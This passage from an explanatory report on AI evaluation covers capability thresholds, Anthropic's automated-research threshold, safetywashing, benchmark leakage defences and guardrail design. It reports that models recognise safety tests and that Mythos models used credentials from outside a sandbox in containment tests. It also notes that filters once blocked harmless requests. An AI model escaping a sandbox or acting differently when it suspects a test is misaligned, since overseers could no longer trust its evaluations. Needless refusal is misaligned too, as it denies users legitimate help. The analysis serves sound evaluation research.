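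Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with its next flagship, so compute may still track capability over several years. Compute is an easy first filter for deciding which models to examine, but it is a poor guide to which of two models above the threshold is more dangerous.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A capability threshold avoids that problem by measuring what models do, but somebody has to define the capability and then detect it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of gains at the normal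 rate.

The second route has several conditions. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra staff or computers alone would not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

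Anthropic also publishes the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research its Claude models carry out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 (AI "leads"), it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. No work had reached AL5.

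To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The cut-off between levels can also exaggerate change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all to AL4 at once.

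In September, Anthropic nevertheless held that the threshold had not been met. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the predecessors of the November models, rates the model well below the company's human researchers and describes its effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends.

The index and that finding are compatible because the index measures who does the work and the finding measures how fast models improve. Suppose the tasks Claude leads once took 26% of all research time and now take none. The other 74% would still need doing, so research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, people would have to do the remaining work 1.48 times as fast as before. AI may well help them do so, since more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, but the 26% figure doesn't show whether it does. Progress may also speed up less than research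 does if experiments have to wait for computers.

By November the finding had changed. METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that the private figures behind that statement implied 1.97. The interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the data can't show whether the acceleration was above or below a factor of 2.

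METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

The estimate of 1.9 is open to doubt because it comes from an index of benchmark scores, which faulty or over-practised benchmarks could distort, and covers only tasks that are easy to grade. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he puts the acceleration at about 1.4, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic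 left unredacted, not the main part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

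Staff impressions are an even rougher guide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times its normal level, on average. Even if these estimates were accurate, they would not measure progress, which Anthropic's policy treats as distinct from productivity.

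On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, which the policy allows. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's direction. He also notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticizes the card's verdict under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

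Anthropic's plans for this situation include recording all critical AI development work, searching those records for threats from people and AI systems, and systematically testing its models' behaviour. In the filing, the company commits to less, saying only that it is "evaluating the implications".

### Safety scores that follow capability

Developers have the opposite incentive on safety benchmarks, where they want a high score and may get one just by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They combined dozens of models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the statistical component that best accounted for the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

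For *n* models without ties, this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 on another safety benchmark, Σ*d*² is 14 and ρ is only 0.3.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with both capability and training compute. A company could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, and they want safety researchers to pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

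But a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety score is meaningless. A model that knows more may actually tell its users fewer falsehoods, which benefits them whatever the cause. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would produce the same correlation. And if researchers avoided every problem that capability helps to solve, they might neglect some important ones. The correlation is a stronger objection to a company's claim that its safety work caused the improvement. To support that claim, the company would have to show that its model is safer than others of similar capability.

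The bias test BBQ is a clear example of the problem Ren and colleagues describe, since Desai and colleagues later found that its scores correlate with reasoning ability. A low correlation with reasoning ability would not have made it a good test, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

### Models that recognise a test

Safety test results apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both, which is harder to assume when the model can tell it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tracked how often a model's written reasoning in safety tests mentioned that it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A single run can't establish the rate for released models, and a model may recognise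 a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic accepts this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Both models did very well on a containment test, in which Anthropic put them in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

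A rough calculation shows how much of the latest drop could be due to the model recognising tests. Suppose Mythos 5.1 recognised none of them, and Mythos 5.2 behaves the same way except that it never escapes when it recognises a test. To lower the rate from 21% to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would need to have recognised about 85% of the scenarios. If it recognised 40%, recognition would have lowered the rate only to about 13%, and the rest of the improvement would be real. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks a test is a game may cheat more than it would for a customer.

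Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and methods for examining a model's internal workings. The transcripts are particularly useful because the model is less likely to treat real work as a test. But they contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that developers create in tests.

### The cost of each error

A false alarm imposes unnecessary safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it knowingly set the filters to block some harmless requests while it worked on their accuracy. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If that is right, much of the earlier blocking inconvenienced users without protecting anyone. At least with Fable 5.2, the inconvenience is smaller than that of a flat refusal, because a less capable Claude model answers the blocked requests.

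If a developer misses a danger, a capable model goes without the safeguards the developer had promised. Detection can be long delayed when the evidence is a trend in benchmark scores, because the research behind the scores is already over. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

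An error in reading a metric can also go unnoticed when the conclusion is correct. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

The two costs determine how much evidence should trigger the safeguards. If *p* is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, acting is worthwhile when

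*p* × cost of a missed danger > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

Safeguards can be worth having even when a model has probably not crossed the danger threshold. If a missed danger is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 5% probability that the model has crossed the threshold is enough to justify them. At 40%, they are justified if a missed danger is more than one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm.

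A developer can also avoid both findings by moving the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such a change can be sensible, for instance if the old wording was too vague to test. But a developer that already knows roughly where its models stand can also change a threshold to escape a duty, and outsiders need the result under both the old and the new definition to tell which has happened. If the coding team's company raises its limit from 50% to 60% after a result of 52%, it no longer has to restrict its assistant, even though the assistant can break into as many programs as before.

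## Safeguards for setting and running targets

A team that pursues a metric can decide how much each test reveals, who sees the tasks, and what to do when the score rises but the outcome doesn't improve. Such safeguards take time or money, or limit the information the team gets, and each deals with only some kinds of failure.

### The Ladder

Every score a developer sees reveals a little about the test's hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a competitor could exploit this on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Competitors submitted their answers, and a public leaderboard showed their scores to five decimal places.

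Suppose a competitor who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The competitor submits 500 lists of random answers, and about half score slightly above 50% by luck. For each question, the competitor then picks the answer that most of those above-50% lists gave. By a rough calculation, this combined list scores about 58%, although it would get only half of any new questions right. An honest team does something similar, more slowly, when it keeps every change that raises its test score.

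The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by a set margin. If the margin is 2 points and a submission beats the best published score by more than that, the Ladder rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of 2 and publishes it. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

| Submission | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 80% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 80% |
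| 3 | 82.7% | 82% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 82% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 84% |

After submission 4, the competitor knows only that this submission did not beat 84%. The competitor now learns very little from random lists, because each lucky record makes the next one harder to set.

Blum and Hardt prove that the published score stays close to the true score of the best submission, however competitors choose what to submit, if the test is very large. For 500 tasks and 100 submissions, their formula guarantees only that the published score is within about 42 points of the true score, with 95% probability and the best choice of margin. With 4,000 tasks, the figure is about 20 points. The case for using the Ladder on smaller tests therefore rests on experiments.

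Blum and Hardt simulated the random-answer attack on 4,000 hidden labels. The bias grew quickly with the number of submissions under Kaggle's method but stayed small under the Ladder, even after they adapted the attack to it. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder changed a few places in the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but not that it helps.

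The experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, publishing a score if the gain over the previous best is larger than one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions. The coding team's new instruction gained 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the Ladder would have published its score, although the team's decision rule kept the old instruction. The Ladder limits how much information a test leaks, but a team still needs a separate rule for deciding what counts as an improvement.

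The simplest form of the Ladder tracks each competitor separately, so it assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that tests 27 anonymous variants, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, creates much the same problem. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead, which works no matter who submits.

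The Ladder gives developers less feedback. A team that makes real gains one point at a time sees no change in its score until they add up to the margin, and it can't tell which changes helped. Blum and Hardt think many developers may already be following the Ladder without knowing it, because they use a test only to check whether their latest version is well above the previous best. This may partly explain why years of tuning did so little damage to the rankings on ImageNet.

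### The reusable holdout

A *held-out test* is test material that developers keep away from the people and processes under evaluation. It loses its value if they consult it repeatedly and act on the results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a program through which developers access the test.

Suppose the coding team has practice tasks that it can use freely and a held-out set that only the program can access. The team sets a threshold of 4 points and a budget of 20 held-out scores. For each version, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than the threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the practice score, which the team already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and reduces the budget by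 one. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

If a version passes 81% of the practice tasks and 80% of the held-out ones, the program returns 81%. After heavy tuning, a version might pass 90% of the practice tasks but only 82% of the held-out ones. The program would then return a figure near 82% and cut the budget to 19. The team can therefore check as many real improvements as it likes, and uses up its budget only when it has overfitted to the practice tasks.

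Dwork and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated analyst that had 10,000 records for training and 10,000 more as a held-out test. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin toss, so no method could be more than 50% accurate on new data. The analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to match the label in both sets and combined them. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets, because the analyst had used the held-out data to choose the attributes. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most 4 points, which was the threshold. When the researchers planted 20 attributes that did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

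The experiment used much weaker settings than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues' theorem would need about 55 million held-out items to guarantee, with 95% probability, errors below 5 points on 100 versions with a budget of ten. No benchmark of expert-written tasks is nearly that large, so a team with 500 tasks can use the method but won't get the guarantee.

### Private and random tests

The Ladder and the reusable holdout prevent developers from fitting a system to particular test items. They don't prevent developers from learning which kinds of task to expect and neglecting everything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a manuscript from 2026, treat this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. (Its footer names the NeurIPS 2026 conference, which does not confirm that the conference accepted it.)

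The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then builds the model it expects to score best. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving abilities that the set doesn't test. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set there are situations where the best-scoring model is worse for society than another the developer could have built. Their proof does not show that this always happens. An untested ability may improve anyway if it depends on the same skills as the tested ones.

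Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks private and draws one at random. The developer has to prepare for every task that might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes the evaluator might have them. Let μ be how often each task matters to society and π be how likely the developer thinks each task is to appear. The value lost is then at most

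4B × TV(μ, π),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. If the developer's beliefs match what society needs, the loss is zero.

However, one random task makes for a very noisy score. With *k* tasks, the variance is about σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across the evaluator's tasks. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but also reveals more about what the evaluator tests. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks from the same distribution in each of *t* rounds, and F tasks are possible, Truong and colleagues give the limit on lost value as

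4B*kt* / (*kt* + F).

The figures in the table are for 1,000 possible tasks, scores from 0 to 1, and ten rounds. The middle column is for a model that passes half of the evaluator's pass-or-fail tasks.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of one round's score | Limit on lost value after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.04 |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.36 |
| 100 | 5 points | 2, so no real limit |

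Since the loss can't exceed 1, the limit of 2 in the last row promises nothing.

 

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. They generously assume that the developer knows every task that matters, starts with beliefs that match society's needs, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as it sees which tasks come up. The figures also depend on how firmly the developer holds its initial beliefs. The proof gives those beliefs the weight of 1,000 observed tasks, but the theorem as worded gives them the weight of only one, which would put the limit above 1 after a single task.

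Evaluators can slow the damage by correcting their blind spots, for example by adding tasks after users report failures. In a simulation with 400 tasks from an academic benchmark, Truong and colleagues found that the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its choice of tasks, but peaked and then declined with regular corrections. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* points out, however, that a benchmark remains exploitable if evaluators refresh its tasks but don't hide the distribution they come from. A company can train for next month's coding puzzles without seeing them, because they will resemble this month's.

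An evaluator that publishes its questions can at least design them to help detect models that have seen the answer key. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026), in *CapBencher*, propose benchmarks with a known cap on the average score a model can achieve without seeing the key. For example, each question might have two equally correct answers, with only one of them, chosen at random, in the key. A model that has never seen the key should then score at most 50% on average, and on 500 such questions it would exceed 55% only about 1% of the time. A weak model could memorise some of the answers and stay under the cap, so a score below the cap is poor evidence that a model hasn't seen the key.

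### What privacy costs

Keeping a test private also excludes people who might find its mistakes. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues add that it risks conflicts of interest, since a company that runs a private benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks. Privacy is also hard to maintain, because testing a model through its developer's online service sends the questions to the developer, which may record them.

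OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept to this agreement, and publishing the problems to let them check would have ruined the test.

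OpenAI does not have the solutions to 50 of the problems, which allows a partial check. If its model did much better on the other 250, that would be a sign of misuse. But with scores near 50%, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 15 points, so a modest advantage could go unnoticed.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions and answers private but publishing what it measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance test, works this way. Its questions are secret until the test, but its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Publishing such information would not have settled the FrontierMath dispute, because outsiders still would not have known who had seen the answers. The owner of a private benchmark also needs to disclose who paid for it and who has access to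 the questions and answers.

### Guardrails and a sealed measure

A change can improve a team's target metric while harming something the metric doesn't measure, as when a bug in Bing raised the target metric but made search results worse. A guardrail metric, which must not worsen by more than a set amount, protects against this. The coding team, for example, might track the share of patches that break another part of the program and allow it to rise by no more than 2 percentage points.

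The wording of the rule affects which changes pass. Suppose the share rises by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +2.5. The rise is not statistically significant, but the interval includes rises above the 2-point limit. If the team accepts any change without a significant rise, almost every change will pass a small, noisy test. If the rule instead requires the whole interval to lie below 2 points, the team needs evidence that the rise is within the limit before accepting a change.

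Adding guardrails can block more harmless changes. If each of ten independent guardrails wrongly blocks 5% of harmless changes, together they will block about 40%. And because the team now works to stay within the limits, it may learn to satisfy the guardrails without protecting the qualities they are meant to measure.

A team needs a *sealed measure*, one that it uses neither in training nor to choose between versions. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, only a measure that was not being optimised could show that quality had started to fall. A sealed measure might be an expert review of fresh bugs or a survey of users some weeks later.

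Each look at the sealed measure makes it less independent, but a team can limit the loss by learning only whether a version passed. Dwork and colleagues analyse one such method, SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no answers and stops after a set number of failures. Suppose a team has made 11 checks with at most two failures. There are 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 possible records of passes and failures, so the probability that the sealed sample gives a misleading result for the next version is at most 67 times what it would be for a first check. If the risk for a first check were one in 10,000, the risk for the next version would be at most 0.67%. If the team saw exact scores, there would be far more possible records, and the bound would be much weaker.

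The drawback of a sealed measure is that the team learns little from a failure. The team has to find the cause in other data, and it can't use the sealed measure to pick the best of several repairs.

### Attacks before release and rules for retirement

Before training against a grader or publishing a benchmark, a team can try to get a high score without doing the work, by submitting an empty answer, a random answer and the output of an agent told to cheat. If any of these passes, the team has found a fault using less compute than a training run would take. BenchJack's success suggests that such attacks are worth the effort, although repairs can leave new weaknesses. A team should also check that each task has an honest solution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a benchmark where many tasks probably had no honest solution.

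Even a sound benchmark becomes less useful as its answers spread and scores approach the maximum. Ganhotra describes a cycle in which the field adopts a fixed benchmark, scores climb, and a newer benchmark replaces it. By the time OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, sales presentations were already regularly citing its scores.

Writing a retirement rule in advance would make that decision depend less on whether the current scores suit the developer. The coding team could agree to retire its benchmark as a target if an audit finds faults in more than 5% of tasks, if a model reproduces original fixes from memory, or if the best score comes within 3 points of the ceiling. It could also agree to do so if its existing validation procedure shows that gains on the benchmark no longer match gains in real repairs. These thresholds are judgements, and no study has established the right ones.

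Replacing a benchmark's tasks makes scores from different years hard to compare. To connect them, the team can run several versions of its assistant on both the old and new benchmarks before retiring the old one. This adds to the cost, and the comparison becomes less reliable as later versions move beyond the range the team tested on both.

### Audit trails and independent evaluators

A buyer who sees only a score can't tell which of these safeguards the seller used. Ganhotra's proposed norm is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and report

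- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed,
- what details the tests require without stating them,
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leakage,
- how much uncertainty remains, and
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check the internal test on which Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its previous model, or the in-house benchmark whose scores the coding company Cursor put first in its announcement of Composer 2.5.

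The second score would be especially informative because it would show, for example, how much of the best model's 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro came from sound tasks. But an audit trail takes a lot of work to produce. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used at least six engineers for each task. A list of the unstated requirements could also help a developer train for them. Ganhotra's argument rests on past failures, and there is no direct evidence yet that audit trails improve buyers' decisions.

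A developer can also leave things out of its own audit trail, which is a reason to bring in independent evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

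METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. The estimate depended on internal data, but Anthropic's redactions kept other researchers from fully checking it. OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol was another limit. An evaluator is more independent if it chooses its own questions, can publish unfavourable results, and doesn't need the developer's goodwill to be invited back. Under voluntary commitments, evaluators still need that goodwill.

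### A worked protocol

Suppose a company has a chat assistant that answers customers' questions and passes difficult cases to a person. Its team wants to improve it over three months. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the protocol | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant solves customers' problems |
| Target | Raise the share of chats that end without a transfer to a person from 60% to 66% |
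| Guardrails | Repeat chats within seven days must not rise by more than 2 points, and false statements about refunds must not rise by more than half a point |
| Sealed check | After eight weeks, staff outside the team phone 1,600 customers of each version and ask whether the assistant solved their problem |
| Stopping rule | Stop tuning if a guardrail fails, or if the 95% interval for the gain in solved problems lies wholly below the predicted gain |
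| Review date | 31 March, when the target and any bonus attached to it expire unless the company renews them |

The company assigns customers to the old or the new version at random, so a quiet month or a faulty product affects both equally. The callers don't know which version a customer used. At five minutes a call, the check takes about 270 hours.

The team also writes down how much it expects solved problems to rise with the target. With the old version, 60% of chats end without a transfer and the assistant solves the problem for 48% of customers, a ratio of 0.8. If that ratio holds for new gains, each extra percentage point on the target should add 0.8 points to the share of customers whose problem is solved.

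After eight weeks, the new version has reached 67%, a point above the target, and both guardrails are within their limits. Solved problems were predicted to rise by 5.6 points, but the callers find a rise from 48.0% to 48.4%, with a 95% interval for the change of −3.1 to +3.9 points. The interval is consistent with no gain and lies entirely below 5.6, so the stopping rule applies. The callers tell the team only that the check has failed.

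The team stops tuning, returns all customers to the old version and looks for the cause in ordinary chats, without using the callers' sample. For each version, it reads 500 chats that ended without a transfer. The customer stopped replying without a solution in 100 of the old version's chats and 140 of the new version's. The new version tends to suggest the same steps again when they fail, and some customers give up. Many of them then phone the company, but the guardrail missed these calls because it counted only repeat chats.

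The training records show no sign that anyone intended this. The metric had always counted an abandoned chat as a success, and tuning made abandoned chats more common. The team changes the rule so that a chat counts as a success only if the customer does not contact the company again by any route within seven days. Before the team uses the new rule, an engineer spends a day looking for ways to cheat it and finds that hiding the phone number would work. The team therefore adds a guardrail for how easily customers can reach a person.

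The team then recalculates the old version's baseline under the new rule and reports it alongside the original 60%. The callers draw a fresh sample for the next check. Nobody receives a bonus for the 67%. On 31 March, the company must decide whether to renew the revised target.
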